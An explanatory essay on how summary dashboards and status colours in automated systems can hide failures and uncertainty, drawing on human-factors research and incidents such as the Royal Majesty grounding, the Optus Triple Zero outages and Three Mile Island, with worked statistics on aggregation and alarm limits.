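# How summary dashboards hide exceptions and uncertainty in automated systems

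## What a summary display keeps and what it drops

A summary display is a screen or report that replaces many measurements with a few figures, colours or sentences. Operators of power grids and water networks, ships' officers, nurses monitoring a ward of patients and engineers running computer services all depend on such displays to supervise automated systems. The automation does the minute-by-minute work, while the person watches for exceptions, which are cases that depart from normal operation and may need someone to act. Because a summary leaves out most of the data behind it, it sometimes hides an exception or the fact that a figure is doubtful. Researchers in human factors, a field between psychology and engineering, have studied for decades how this happens in cockpits, control rooms and hospitals.

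One operator in a control room watches 200 automated pumping stations that move drinking water around a region. (The example and its numbers are invented.) Once a minute, each station sends 12 measurements, including outlet pressure, flow, motor speed, motor current and bearing temperature. The operator therefore receives 2,400 figures a minute. Reading one set at a second per figure would take 40 minutes, and by then newer values would have replaced the first ones about 40 times. So the screen shows only a green panel, a mean outlet pressure of 4.0 bar, and a list of alarms, which is currently empty.

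### Raw data can hide a fault too

Replacing a summary with all the underlying data fails too. *Can We Ever Escape from Data Overload?* (Woods, Patterson and Roth, 1998) explains that people become overloaded when they have more data in front of them than they can interpret in the time they have. The scarce resource is attention, as the economist Herbert Simon had argued. When lightning struck the Apollo 12 spacecraft, every alarm light in mission control came on, and one controller recalled that the lights "were absolutely no help at all". Accident investigators have repeatedly reported that all the necessary data was physically there, but nobody could put it together.

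Woods and colleagues think designers misread data overload when they treat it as clutter and remove data from the screen, because the meaning of a reading depends on what else is going on. For example, a message that a valve is closed may be routine. If the plant's current mode needs the valve open, the same message indicates a fault, and the seriousness of that fault depends on whether the flow has another route and whether the tank it feeds is running low. No fixed ranking of data by importance can account for these differences. One nuclear accident scenario is hard for operators because a reading that is usually unimportant becomes important.

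Developers reply that operators can always call up the hidden data, but operators will only do so if they already suspect it matters. This objection seems right, though the report bases its diagnosis on case studies and gives no rate at which filters hide something important. The report also acknowledges that its preferred remedies, such as displays built around a model of the process, fail in their own ways when the model is wrong.

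Experts can sometimes read a dense page of figures very well. In August 1977 the astronomer Jerry Ehman wrote "Wow!" beside a run of six characters on a printout from an Ohio radio telescope. The page had 50 columns of characters, one for each channel, and would have meant little to a layperson. Ehman could spot the signal partly because the printout was already a summary. Its designer had subtracted the usual background, so each character gave the signal's strength above that level, and a strong signal stood out from the blanks and low digits. Ehman and his colleagues also knew what a source in the sky looks like as it passes through the telescope's beam.

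### One failing station

Suppose the pump at Station 88 is wearing out. Its controller holds the outlet pressure at 4.0 bar by running the motor faster, and the motor current climbs from 60 to 75 amps over a week. A safety switch will stop the motor at 90 amps.

To deal with this, the operator needs situation awareness, which the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley divides into three levels. At the first, perception, the operator sees that the current is 75 amps and rising. At the second, comprehension, the operator works out that the pump is probably worn, because it needs more power to do the same job. At the third, projection, the operator predicts that at this rate the motor will stop in about a week, and sends a crew before then.

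Each level depends on the one below it. An operator looking at the green panel cannot reach the first level, because the panel doesn't show the current. A table of all 2,400 figures would show the 75 amps, but most operators would still get no further than the first level, because 75 amps may be normal for the bigger pump at the next station. Operators need to see how the current has changed from Station 88's own past readings, and neither the panel nor the table shows that.

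### Where the doubt in a figure comes from

Uncertainty is how far the true state may differ from what the display shows. Some of it comes from measurement. If a sensor accurate to 0.1 bar reads 4.0 bar, the pressure is between 3.9 and 4.1 bar. If the sensor's inlet is blocked, it may keep reading 4.0 bar even as the pressure changes.

Turning data into a picture can introduce errors even when the data itself is certain, according to a review of ways to display uncertainty by DST Group, Australia's defence research organisation. Smoothing, for example, can hide a short drop in pressure. If the pressure at a station is 4.0 bar for 57 minutes and 1.0 bar for three, the hourly average is 3.85 bar, which looks like a slightly weak hour even though every reading was correct. Aggregation, which combines many measurements into one by adding, averaging or taking the worst, has the same effect across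 stations as smoothing has across time.

A summary can also hide missing coverage. If 12 of the 200 stations have lost their radio link and the other 188 all report normal operation, a panel that counts only the stations that report will show 100% normal. In general, if *n* of *N* stations report and *k* of those are normal, the true share of normal stations is between *k*/*N* and (*k* + *N* − *n*)/*N*, assuming the reports are right. Here that is 94% to 100%. The lower end deserves more weight than it usually gets, since a power cut that stops a pump may well disable its radio too.

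### Six ways to lose a fact

A designer of the invented control room could lose Station 88, or a worse case, by any of these routes:

- Averaging dilutes a single failure, so that one station at zero pressure moves the mean of 200 only from 4.00 to 3.98 bar, much as emergency calls failed on Australia's Optus network in 2025 while ordinary traffic looked healthy.
- Cutting at a threshold erases differences on either side of it, so that with a warning set at 80 amps Station 88 at 75 looks the same as a station at 55.
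- Showing missing data as normal leaves a station that has lost its link in the green it had when it last reported.
- Suppressing alarms spares the operator alarm fatigue, the decline in people's response to alarms after many that needed no action, at the risk of holding back one that did.
- Dropping the error range makes "4.0 bar" look equally firm whether the sensor is good to 0.1 bar or to 1 bar.
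- Omitting facts from prose produces a shift report such as "all stations held pressure overnight", which is true and leaves out the motor current.

### Why the operator cannot simply make up the loss

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) gives the classic reasons to doubt that the person at the screen will catch what the automation misses. Bainbridge, a psychologist who worked on industrial process control, argues that designers automate the tasks they know how to specify and leave the operator to watch the automation and take over when it cannot handle a situation.

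Taking over from an automated system requires skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator changes a process with a few smooth actions, while an inexperienced one makes it swing back and forth around the target. After months of only watching, an experienced operator may control the process like an inexperienced one. Operators also lose knowledge of the plant, because they build it by acting and seeing the result, and they lose their sense of what the process is doing right now. Manual operators used to come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get that sense, but an operator who has just been called in by an alarm doesn't have that time. Operators usually have to take over when something has already gone wrong, which requires more skill than average.

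Watching is no easier. Bainbridge cites laboratory studies in which even highly motivated people could not effectively watch a source where very little happens for more than about half an hour. Designers therefore add alarms, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm system itself breaks. Making operators keep a written log doesn't solve the problem either, since people can write numbers down without noticing what they are.

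Her most relevant point for displays is that an automatic controller that compensates for a fault also camouflages it until it is beyond control. This happens at Station 88, where the controller holds steady the pressure that the panel shows. She wanted the automation to monitor unusual movements in the variables as well, and she wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously". She also passed on a warning that a display ideal for normal conditions can hide abnormal ones as they develop.

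Bainbridge's five-page paper reports no experiment of its own but makes a good argument from other people's studies. It also allows for exceptions. Operators who handle frequent alarms get plenty of practice, and a short period of manual control each shift, or time on a simulator, can keep skills up. One might add that 200 stations together will produce common faults, though not rare ones, often enough to keep a crew in practice, even if each station rarely fails. Bainbridge's last irony is that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training.

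### Automation bias and the Royal Majesty

Lack of practice is one weakness. Another is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output despite contrary evidence. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) distinguishes errors of omission, where a person fails to act because the system raised no alert, from errors of commission, where a person follows the system's wrong instruction.

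On the evening of 10 June 1995, the cruise ship Royal Majesty, sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people aboard, ran onto a shoal near Nantucket, about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. The antenna cable of the GPS receiver had come loose about 33 hours earlier, less than an hour into the voyage. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from speed and heading and does not account for drift. The autopilot did not detect the switch, and the central console went on displaying positions with no visible sign that their source had changed. An alarm meant to catch bad positions compared the receiver's position with the autopilot's own dead reckoning and sounded if they differed by more than 200 metres. But both were now reckoning in the same way, so they could agree closely while both were wrong.

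The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) describes the officers' part. They plotted hourly positions from the GPS and treated Loran-C, a land-based radio system, as a backup. The chief officer testified that he compared the two at 17:00 and 18:00 and found them about a mile apart, which is hard to reconcile with an error of 17 miles a few hours later. At about 18:45 he saw a radar target where and when he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes, and took it for that buoy. Glare on the water kept him from checking by eye. When the captain asked, the chief officer said the ship had passed the buoy, and the captain didn't ask whether anyone had seen it.

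After dark the lookouts reported a yellow light and then several high red lights off the port side. The second officer acknowledged both reports and did nothing further. Shortly before the grounding, according to Professional Mariner's *Automated out of the loop and onto a shoal*, a lookout called out "blue and white water dead ahead", and the second officer again took no action.

The NTSB listed the officers' "overreliance" on the automated bridge first among the probable causes, but it also named the company's poor training and the design of the bridge system. That division of blame seems fair. The console displayed the position without the one fact the officers needed to judge how far to trust it, but they did not need the console to act on the lookouts' reports. The problem did not end with 1990s equipment. The Maritime Executive's *Overreliance on GPS Nearly Caused Grounding in Great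 Barrier Reef* (2024) describes how a faulty GPS unit nearly put the bulk carrier Rosco Poplar aground in May 2022, before a marine pilot prevented the grounding at the last minute.

An accident can't show how common the bias is, or whether the people involved were biased rather than reasonably trusting equipment that had always worked. Experimenters therefore count the cases in which a person first judges correctly and then switches to the system's wrong answer. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of software that assists pathologists, takes this narrower measure from an earlier review. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct its mistakes when a correction took extra effort, or when they already thought well of AI.

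People also err in the opposite direction, by rejecting correct advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at West Point, the US military academy, with members of the general public on an identification task with AI advice. In both groups, rejecting correct advice was significantly more common than accepting wrong advice. This is evidence against the assumption that operators believe whatever a machine tells them. However, as the paper notes, the experiment tested only errors of commission. An operator looking at a green panel and an empty alarm list has no advice to reject, so the risk there is an error of omission.

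## Choosing which figures to combine

Operators can only notice failures that their screen can show, which depends on which measurements its designer combined. On 18 September 2025, the Australian phone company Optus was monitoring emergency calls as a single national total. Three quarters of emergency calls in the affected part of the country failed for almost 14 hours, and nobody saw anything odd in the total.

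### The Optus outage of September 2025

Optus had hired the equipment maker Nokia for network operations work, including upgrading the software on 18 firewalls, devices that control the traffic through a network. Nokia's engineers finished 15 without trouble and started on the sixteenth at about 12:30 in the morning. They had left the firewall in service during six earlier upgrades of the same kind. This time a network engineer had doubts about the procedure and isolated the firewall first, but nobody diverted the traffic that normally passed through it. Nokia had chosen a procedure from 2022 that did not automatically include that step, and three of its engineers had reviewed the procedure without noticing the omission.

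The network found another route for ordinary calls but not for emergency calls. Most people who dialled Triple Zero (000), Australia's emergency number, from South Australia, Western Australia, the Northern Territory and part of New South Wales could not get through. A mobile phone should try another company's network when its own cannot carry an emergency call. According to iTnews' *Optus review uncovers 40-60 second delay with emergency calling camp-on*, switching networks could take 40 to 60 seconds, and people in an emergency are unlikely to wait that long.

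Optus learned how serious the problem was at about 1:30 in the afternoon, when a customer contacted the company directly. South Australian police got in touch 20 minutes later. Five customers had already told the Optus call centre that they couldn't reach Triple Zero, two of them early in the morning, but it did not pass their reports on. One such complaint might mean a faulty phone. Five on the same day suggest a network fault, but only someone who sees all five can recognise this. Optus missed this warning because it didn't combine the reports, although it missed others by combining too much.

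### Whether any alarm sounded

In an independent review commissioned by the Optus board and published by the company in December 2025, Kerry Schott found that Optus could not identify failures in a single region because it aggregated its monitoring of emergency calls at the national level. The engineers who checked that the upgrade had worked did not notice that more calls were failing. Lorin Hochstein, who writes about software failures, quotes the review at length in Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus*.

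She also found that two alerts went off during the upgrade, one at Nokia and one at Optus. Nokia's engineers took theirs for a false alarm caused by the upgrade work. The Optus engineers opened an incident and asked Nokia whether the upgrade explained their alert, but nobody investigated either alert further.

This conflicts with a draft of the public statement by Optus's chief executive, Stephen Rue, from two days after the outage. According to the draft, which Australia's Department of Infrastructure later released under freedom-of-information law, "there were no alarms to alert us" that some emergency calls were failing. The two accounts could be consistent if the alerts reported a general fault and no alarm covered emergency calls in particular. However, AAP's *Mistakes gaps during deadly Optus triple zero outage* describes them as early alerts about the problem. More likely, Optus didn't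 know about its own alerts when it wrote the draft. Schott had three months to investigate, so her account deserves more weight.

The draft also said that ordinary calls were connecting and that national call volumes "did not raise any red flags". That part was probably accurate, as the arithmetic below shows.

### How many calls failed

Published counts of affected calls run from 10 to 1,005. At 2:52 pm on the day of the outage, Optus told the department it had fixed the problem and that up to 10 calls might have been affected. The next afternoon, the communications regulator, ACMA, told the department the number was over 600. In his *Senate Estimates Opening Statement*, Chisholm, a deputy secretary of the department, said the outage had prevented over 600 calls from connecting.

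That figure includes calls that got through. AAP reported from the review that people made 605 emergency calls in the affected area during the outage, and 455 of them failed. The Senate inquiry's final report of September 2026 uses the same two numbers, according to The Point's *Triple Zero should be brought under government control, Senate inquiry recommends*. The best available count is therefore 455 failures, or 75%, so the first estimate was too low by a factor of about 45. The unit is somewhat uncertain, because Telstra, which answers Triple Zero calls from every network, cites Optus as counting 605 "unique service numbers". That would mean phones rather than calls, and a caller may well dial more than once.

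The largest number comes from the regulator's court case. ACMA (2026) alleges that Optus breached two legal obligations on 1,005 occasions, by failing to give callers access to the emergency service and by failing to carry their calls to the point where Telstra takes over. The total does not come from counting each failed call twice, since 1,005 is an odd number and twice 455 is only 910. Journalists have interpreted the figure differently. At the maximum penalty of A$250,000 per breach, 1,005 breaches would cost about A$251 million, which matches Information Age's *Optus faces 250m Triple Zero lawsuit* (2026). A later article in the same magazine put the possible cost at $500 million, which would need twice as many breaches, but ACMA's wording fits the lower figure better.

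The death count also changed, from the four Optus reported in the first days to the two it eventually linked to the outage. Coroners are still investigating.

### The dilution rule

Suppose one group of callers makes a share *s* of all calls and fails at rate *f*, while everyone else fails at rate *g*. The total failure rate is

*F* = *s* × *f* + (1 − *s*) × *g*

If a group makes up a share *s* of all cases and its failure rate rises by *d*, the overall failure rate rises by *s* × *d*, provided nothing else changes. A small group can therefore fail almost completely without changing the overall rate much.

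In the Optus outage, affected callers made 605 emergency calls over 14 hours, or about 43 an hour, of which about 32 failed. iTnews' *Telstra emergency call ops did not spot Optus triple zero outage* reports that Telstra answered around 11.7 million emergency calls in the financial year to June 2025, or about 1,330 an hour. The affected callers' share *s* was therefore about 3.2%. If almost none of their calls normally fail, *d* was about 75 percentage points, and the national failure rate rose by only 2.4 points.

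A change of that size is noticeable only if it is large compared with the figure's normal variation. If people call independently of one another, the standard deviation of an hourly count (roughly, how far it usually is from its average) is the square root of that average. For the affected region that is √43, or about 6.6 calls, so losing 32 calls is a drop of nearly five standard deviations. Chance alone would produce a drop that large in fewer than one hour in a million. For the whole country the standard deviation is √1,330, or about 36 calls, so the same loss is less than one standard deviation, and chance produces a drop that large about one hour in five.

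Telstra's evidence to the Senate inquiry supports this. The company said the missing calls fell within the variation it sees every day. Another 66 callers had reached Triple Zero through a different network, and Telstra could not detect that increase either, because it was fewer than five calls an hour across a region at least as large as western Europe.

Telstra's total covers every phone company, so the figure Optus was watching must have been smaller. If we assume Optus carried a quarter of the calls, its national total was about 330 an hour, and the loss was still only 1.8 standard deviations. In general, a loss of *L* calls reaches three standard deviations only if the total is below (*L*/3)², which is about 114 for a loss of 32 calls an hour.

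Real call volumes vary more than this model assumes, with fewer calls at night and more during a storm. These swings are roughly proportional to the number of calls, so they obscure the loss more in the national total. A 10% swing is four calls in the affected region but 133 nationally, about four times the loss. Waiting longer helps in theory, because over 14 hours the 455 failures add up to more than three standard deviations of the national total. But detecting them this way would require predicting a normal day's calls to within about 2%.

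A large enough failure does show up in a total. In November 2023 the whole Optus network went down, and ACMA found that 2,145 people could not reach the emergency service. iTnews' *Comms dept staffers with Optus unable to call Triple Zero during outage* reports that Telstra may have spotted the problem by comparing its call volume with a previous day's.

### Counting failures instead of calls

National aggregation may not fully explain the missed outage, because the type of event counted also matters. Telstra could count only calls that arrived, but Optus could count failed calls, which are normally much rarer. An extra 32 failures would therefore stand out more than 32 missing calls. Assuming that 1% of emergency calls fail in a normal hour, about 13 of 1,330 do, with a standard deviation of 3.6. Another 32 failures would be a rise of almost nine standard deviations, even in the national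 figure. If 10% normally fail, perhaps because callers hang up early, the same rise is only 2.8 standard deviations.

Judging how far the national total hid the problem therefore requires knowing Optus's usual failure rate for emergency calls. If that rate was low, a national count of failed calls would have been enough to reveal the problem, provided that someone was looking at it.

Even within the region, combining emergency calls with ordinary ones would hide the outage. If one call in a thousand is an emergency call (again an assumption), losing three quarters of them raises the failure rate for all calls by 0.075 percentage points. The early checks at Optus correctly showed ordinary calls connecting normally, but the engineers couldn't tell from this whether Triple Zero calls were connecting. They needed a separate figure for emergency calls in the affected region.

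### Who or what was to blame

According to the Schott review, the mistakes "can only be explained by a lack of care" and by poor discipline in following procedure. Hochstein objects that anyone can point to a graph after an accident and say that it shows a problem. To prevent the next accident, he argues, an investigator has to find out why the people checking the upgrade missed the problem at the time. He asks whether the standard dashboards made the rising failure rate hard to see, but cannot tell from the review. He also points out that the engineer correctly carried out a faulty procedure that colleagues had approved.

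Hochstein's objection is convincing about the checks after the upgrade. If the engineers were looking at national call volume, it had changed by less than it does in an ordinary hour, so checking more carefully would not have helped. His objection is less convincing about the alerts. He argues that signals in operations work are often ambiguous, which is fair, but the Optus engineers considered theirs worth opening an incident for and then did not follow up.

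Hochstein is also a little hard on Schott, who did identify the national aggregation. But she lists it as one of ten mistakes, although it may explain another of them, the failure to notice that more calls were failing. Hochstein raises a good question but can't answer it, because he had no more access to the screens than any other reader of the review.

### State-by-state monitoring and the outage of 2026

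On 21 September 2025 Rue announced that Optus was monitoring emergency call volumes and failure rates state by state, around the clock. By the dilution rule, this should help a lot with a failure that affects most of a state, but less with smaller ones. A week later a single Optus tower at Dapto, in New South Wales, blocked nine emergency calls, according to the news site Region. Nine calls are about as hard to see in the total for Australia's most populous state as a few hundred were in the national total.

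Optus had another large outage on 11 September 2026 (Information Age, *Another Optus mobile outage blocks 46 Triple Zero calls*, 2026). For 76 minutes, customers in parts of Victoria, South Australia, Tasmania and the Northern Territory had trouble making calls. About 190,000 of them could not connect after two attempts, and 46 emergency calls failed. Police in Victoria completed around 40 welfare checks and reported no adverse outcomes (The Straits Times, *Singtel-owned Optus apologises for outage that disrupted emergency calls in Australia*).

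About 36 emergency calls an hour failed, close to the 32 an hour of the year before. This time Optus says that it identified the problem "within minutes through its network monitoring systems", whereas in 2025 it and Nokia took 13 hours to understand what was wrong. The state-by-state figures may not explain the improvement, because in 2026 so many ordinary calls also failed that even a crude monitor of ordinary traffic should have picked up the problem. In its statement, Optus credits its monitoring in general and does not single out the new figures. Another fault that blocked only emergency calls in one region would be a better test of them, but there is no public record of one on that scale since.

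### Why percentiles cannot be averaged

Averaging makes some figures misleading. Companies that run websites usually report response times as percentiles, because an average can hide a minority of very slow requests. The 99th percentile is the time within which 99% of requests finish.

In an invented example, one server answers 9,000 requests with a 99th percentile response time of 100 milliseconds, and another answers 1,000 requests that all take 5 seconds. The average of the two percentiles, 0.1 and 5 seconds, is 2.55 seconds. Weighting them by the number of requests gives 0.59 seconds. Finding the true figure requires ordering all 10,000 requests from fastest to slowest and taking the 9,900th. At most 90 requests on the first server took longer than 100 milliseconds, so even if all of those took longer than 5 seconds, the 9,900th request came from the second server, and the combined 99th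 percentile is 5 seconds.

The average can also be far too high. If the first server answers 9,950 requests, all in 100 milliseconds, and the second answers only 50, the average of the two percentiles is still 2.55 seconds, but the percentile for all requests combined is 100 milliseconds. A dashboard could therefore display 2.55 seconds whether one request in ten is very slow or almost none are.

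The solution is to store counts instead of percentiles. Each server records how many requests took less than 50 milliseconds, how many took 50 to 100, and so on. The dashboard adds the counts from all the servers and works out the percentile from the totals, which is accurate to within one band. Even a correct 99th percentile leaves out the slowest 1% of requests, so it may not change if 50 requests in 10,000 never finish.

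### Simpson's paradox

The dilution rule assumes that each group's share of the traffic stays the same. When the shares change, a total can improve while every group in it gets worse. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox, after Edward Simpson, who described it in 1951. The invented control room could run into it when counting how often a pump fails to start:

| Stations | Last month | This month |
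|---|---|---|
| Lowland | 20 of 1,000 starts failed (2%) | 54 of 1,800 starts failed (3%) |
| Hill | 100 of 1,000 starts failed (10%) | 24 of 200 starts failed (12%) |
| All | 120 of 2,000 starts failed (6%) | 78 of 2,000 starts failed (3.9%) |

The total failure rate has fallen by about a third, even though both kinds of station have become less reliable. It fell because the hill stations, where pumps fail more often, accounted for only a tenth of all starts this month, down from half last month.

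This can easily happen in an automated system, because a fault may shift work to other equipment. If the hill pumps become unreliable, the control software may start them less often and use the lowland pumps more, so the total improves because of the fault.

To remove the effect, the operator can apply last month's shares to this month's rates. Half of 3% plus half of 12% is 7.5%, which is worse than last month's 6%. The total is still correct, since there were 42 fewer failed starts. It is the right figure for counting failures, but an operator who wants to know whether the pumps are wearing out should look at the groups or the adjusted figure.

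### Short failures in long averages

Averaging over time dilutes a failure in the same way, except that *s* is a share of time rather than of traffic. The invented three-minute drop from 4.0 to 1.0 bar, which lowered the hourly mean by 0.15 bar, lowers the daily mean by only 0.006 bar. A display that rounds to one decimal place would not show the change.

To save space, many monitoring systems keep readings for each minute for only a few weeks, and then store just hourly or daily averages. An engineer who looks back after a few months may not see a brief drop in pressure. Storing the lowest and highest reading of each period alongside the mean would preserve it, though this means storing three numbers instead of one. A single faulty reading can distort the minimum, so it's useful to store the number of minutes below a limit as well. A count of three minutes below 2 bar is hard to confuse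 with one faulty reading.

Averages over long periods also make poor standards of comparison. Telstra compared its call volumes with a daily average calculated from a year of calls. That average works out to 1,330 calls in every hour, including the hour before dawn, when most people are asleep. Comparing each hour with the same hour in previous weeks removes most of the daily pattern, making smaller losses visible.

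### Grouping by what can fail together

Splitting a total helps only if the groups match the part of the system that failed. For Optus, state totals were a better choice than a national total, but the area served by a firewall does not follow state borders. Two callers in New South Wales lost access to Triple Zero in 2025 because they lived near the border and their phones had connected to towers in South Australia. Counting calls by the caller's state would put them in the wrong group. The Dapto failure affected one tower, and the 2026 outage began with a hardware fault at an exchange, according to iTnews' *Optus outage attributed to hardware failure at exchange*. In each case, the natural group is everything that depends on the same piece of equipment.

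Suppose that in the invented control room a power line fails and stops all eight stations connected to it. The operator could see the same eight failures in any of these ways:

| How the designer groups the 200 stations | Worst group on the screen |
|---|---|
| All together | 8 of 200 stopped (4%) |
| By pump model, 4 groups of 50 | 3 of 50 stopped (6%) |
| By district, 20 groups of 10 | 2 of 10 stopped (20%) |
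| By power line, 25 groups of 8 | 8 of 8 stopped (100%) |

Only the last one gives the operator a good idea of the cause. But grouping by power line would do little for a fault in one pump model, so a designer usually needs several groupings of the same data. One way to choose them is as follows:

1. List the parts that can fail separately, such as power lines, radio masts, pump models and versions of the control software. Include kinds of traffic as well as equipment, since the Optus fault blocked one kind of call and spared the rest.
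2. For each group, record the number of failures, the number of attempts and the number of members that are reporting.
3. Check that each group is big enough. If a failure removes a share *d* of the *n* events expected in an hour, the drop is *d* × √*n* standard deviations. To reach three, *n* must be at least (3/*d*)², which is 16 events an hour for a failure that removes three quarters of them, and 900 for one that removes a tenth. At exactly those sizes a failure would cross the limit in only about half of the hours, so the group should be larger in practice.
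4. Show the worst group by name, with its count, beside the total. For example, "192 of 200 stations running. Line 14: 0 of 8 running."

The check on size limits how finely a designer can divide the data. If South Australia made 20 of the 43 emergency calls an hour (an assumed share), losing three quarters of them would be a drop of about 3.4 standard deviations, compared with nearly five for the whole affected region. An individual tower might carry only one emergency call every few hours, so nobody could distinguish a broken tower from a quiet one by checking hourly volume. For groups that small, the designer has to count calls over a longer period or have the equipment place test calls.

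The count matters in the display because small groups can reach extreme percentages by chance. In a group of two stations, one stopped station is 50%. If the screen ranks groups by percentage, the smallest ones will keep appearing at the top. It's better to rank them by how many standard deviations each has moved from its own usual level. The screen should also show how many other groups are over the limit, since showing only the worst group hides the others.

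### The cost of more groups

Each extra group adds another chance of a false alarm. If the limit is three standard deviations in one direction, a normally distributed figure crosses the limit by chance in about 0.135% of checks. Checking 50 groups every hour means 1,200 checks and about 1.6 false alarms a day. Splitting each group into emergency and ordinary calls doubles that to 3.2. A designer who keeps adding groups will at some point catch fewer real failures because of alarm fatigue.

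When the failures that matter are large, a stricter limit can reduce false alarms with little loss of detection. At four standard deviations, the 50 groups give about one false alarm every 26 days, and the Optus loss, measured across the affected region, would still have crossed the limit within an hour at average call volume. It might have taken longer in the middle of the night, when there are fewer calls. Another option is to keep the limit at three standard deviations and raise an alarm only when two hours in a row cross it. This gives less than one false alarm a year if the hours are independent, but it delays alarms by an hour.

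In practice, call numbers in different hours and groups aren't independent. A storm or a public holiday changes many of them at once, so false alarms come in clusters and more often than estimated here. A designer can get a more realistic estimate by applying the proposed groups and limits to a year of past records and counting the resulting alarms.

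## Turning measurements into status colours

Most control-room screens show each figure as a colour: green for normal, amber for attention needed soon, and red for action needed now. The designer sets two limits, and the software compares every new reading with them. In the invented control room, a motor's status turns amber at 80 amps and red at 85, and the safety switch stops the motor at 90.

### What a limit removes

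Station 88, with the worn pump, has a green tile because it is drawing 75 amps, but that figure is rising by 15 amps a week. Station 31 has an amber tile because it is drawing 82 amps, as it has for a year. An operator who goes by colour will send the crew to Station 31, even though Station 88's motor is a week from reaching its limit and stopping.

Station 88 will turn amber in 2.3 days, which leaves 4.7 days before the motor stops. That is enough time if a crew can come within a day, but not if a new pump takes a week to arrive. The designer could lower the amber limit to 75 amps, but then a station that normally runs at 76 would stay amber permanently. It would be better to colour the tile by the time left, and show amber when that is under ten days. The time left is the gap between the reading and the safety limit, divided by the rate of rise.

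This only works if the software measures the rise over a long enough period. If each reading can be off by 2 amps, two readings a day apart could show a steady current rising by 4 amps a day, nearly twice Station 88's real rate. Over a week, the same errors add up to less than 0.6 amps a day.

Colours also leave out how long a reading has stayed near a limit. A motor that has spent all day at 79 amps has the same green tile as one that reached 79 for a minute. If a motor hovers around 80, its tile will flicker between green and amber. Designers usually prevent this by letting the tile return to green only below a lower figure, such as 77, but then a motor at 78 amps can have either colour, depending on its earlier readings.

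The limit itself may also be wrong. On 14 August 2003 a blackout spread from northern Ohio across much of the north-eastern United States and into Canada. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*, the grid was within all its limits just before 15:05, an hour before the collapse. Investigators simulated more than 800 possible failures from that point, and none would have broken a limit. But if the Perry nuclear plant had stopped, the area around Cleveland and Akron could have taken only 150 megawatts more demand, about 2% of its load, before it risked voltage collapse.

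FirstEnergy, the utility there, treated 90% of normal voltage as the acceptable minimum. In the simulations, losing Perry after the first big line failed at 15:05 would have raised the point of collapse at one substation to 92.5%. A reading of 91% would then have been within the company's limit but below the point of collapse. This did not happen, because Perry was still running at the time.

### Combining 200 colours into one

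The simplest way to combine colours is worst-of, where the whole takes the colour of its worst part. Microsoft's *Operations Manager Management Pack Authoring*, a guide to the company's server-monitoring software, calls this the most common policy.

Suppose each of the 200 stations is faulty 0.5% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all of them are healthy is 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 37%, so a worst-of panel is red about 63% of the time. A panel that shows the share of healthy stations averages 99.5%, because one station is faulty on average, and it stays between 98.5% and 100% about 98% of the time.

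The red is always correct, but it soon stops being useful. About 63% of new faults change nothing on the screen because another station has already turned the panel red. Worst-of works much better for small groups. With ten stations, the panel would be red only 5% of the time.

These figures assume that stations fail independently. If each power line served eight stations, which failed only when the line did, and each of the 25 lines was down 0.5% of the time, the panel would be red only 12% of the time. The average number of faulty stations would be the same.

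The share of healthy stations has the opposite weakness. By the dilution rule, one failed station lowers it by only half a percentage point. A third option is to turn the panel red when a set number of stations fail. If that number is five, independent faults will turn the panel red for about 36 minutes a week.

| Rule | Time spent red if faults are independent | One station stops | Eight stations stop |
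|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-of | 63% | Red | Red |
| Share healthy, red below 95% | Almost none | Green (99.5%) | Green (96%) |
| Red at five failures | 0.35% | Green | Red |

(The last two columns assume that every other station is healthy.)

Designers who set a tolerated share of failures should check how the software rounds it. Microsoft's documentation for Service Fabric, a platform for running applications across many machines, describes a setting for the percentage of failures to tolerate. The default is zero, which is equivalent to a worst-of rule. For other values, the software rounds up the number of failures allowed so that small groups can tolerate one. A tolerance of 1% then allows one failure among 20 machines, which is 5% of them.

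None of these rules accounts for the consequences of a failure. One station may be a town's only water supply, while another fills a reservoir that holds two days of water. Designers can weight each station by, for instance, how many people would lose water if it failed. Microsoft's *How to create a custom dependency monitor (Part 1)* describes a crude version of this, in which a failure in a less important component turns the overall status amber but never red.

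Fixed weights don't work when equipment has a backup. Suppose two stations supply water to a town of 30,000 people, and either can supply the whole town alone. Losing one cuts off nobody, so each has a weight of zero, even though losing both cuts off all 30,000. A best-of rule, where the whole takes the colour of its healthiest part, correctly shows whether the town has water. But it stays green after the first failure, when the operator ought to know that the town has lost its backup.

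Grid operators can deal with this through contingency analysis, which simulates the loss of each important line or power plant in turn and checks whether the rest of the system could cope. This measures how close the system is to trouble, rather than how much has already failed. In simulations of the grid after the first big line failed in Ohio, either of two further failures would have overloaded several other lines beyond their emergency ratings. FirstEnergy did not run a contingency analysis that afternoon, and did not routinely run them.

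### Three Mile Island and the valve lamp

All these rules assume that the colour of each part reflects its condition. On 28 March 1979, at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, a relief valve in the reactor's cooling system opened to let off pressure and then failed to close. A lamp in the control room showed that the valve had been sent a signal to close. The operators took this to mean that it was closed, and the reactor lost coolant for over two hours. The plant had installed the lamp only after the valve stuck open a year earlier.

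A sensor on the valve itself would have revealed the difference. There were also indirect signs, but the operators did not heed them, according to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island. The news site BTW Media lists these signs as an unusually hot drain pipe, rising radiation and a filling sump in the containment building, and falling pressure in the reactor. An operator who combined them could have worked out that the valve was open, but the lamp was easier to interpret.

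The water level in the pressurizer, the tank that controls coolant pressure, also misled the operators. Because the level was high even though the reactor was losing coolant, they cut the emergency water supply from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The Commission concluded that if they had not done this, the core would have escaped damage even with the valve stuck open.

A correct lamp would probably have prevented the damage too, because the operators could have stopped the leak by shutting a second valve, the block valve. In 1977 a valve of the same type as the leaking one stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. Operators there shut the block valve after about 20 minutes, and there were no serious consequences, although that reactor was running at only 9% of full power.

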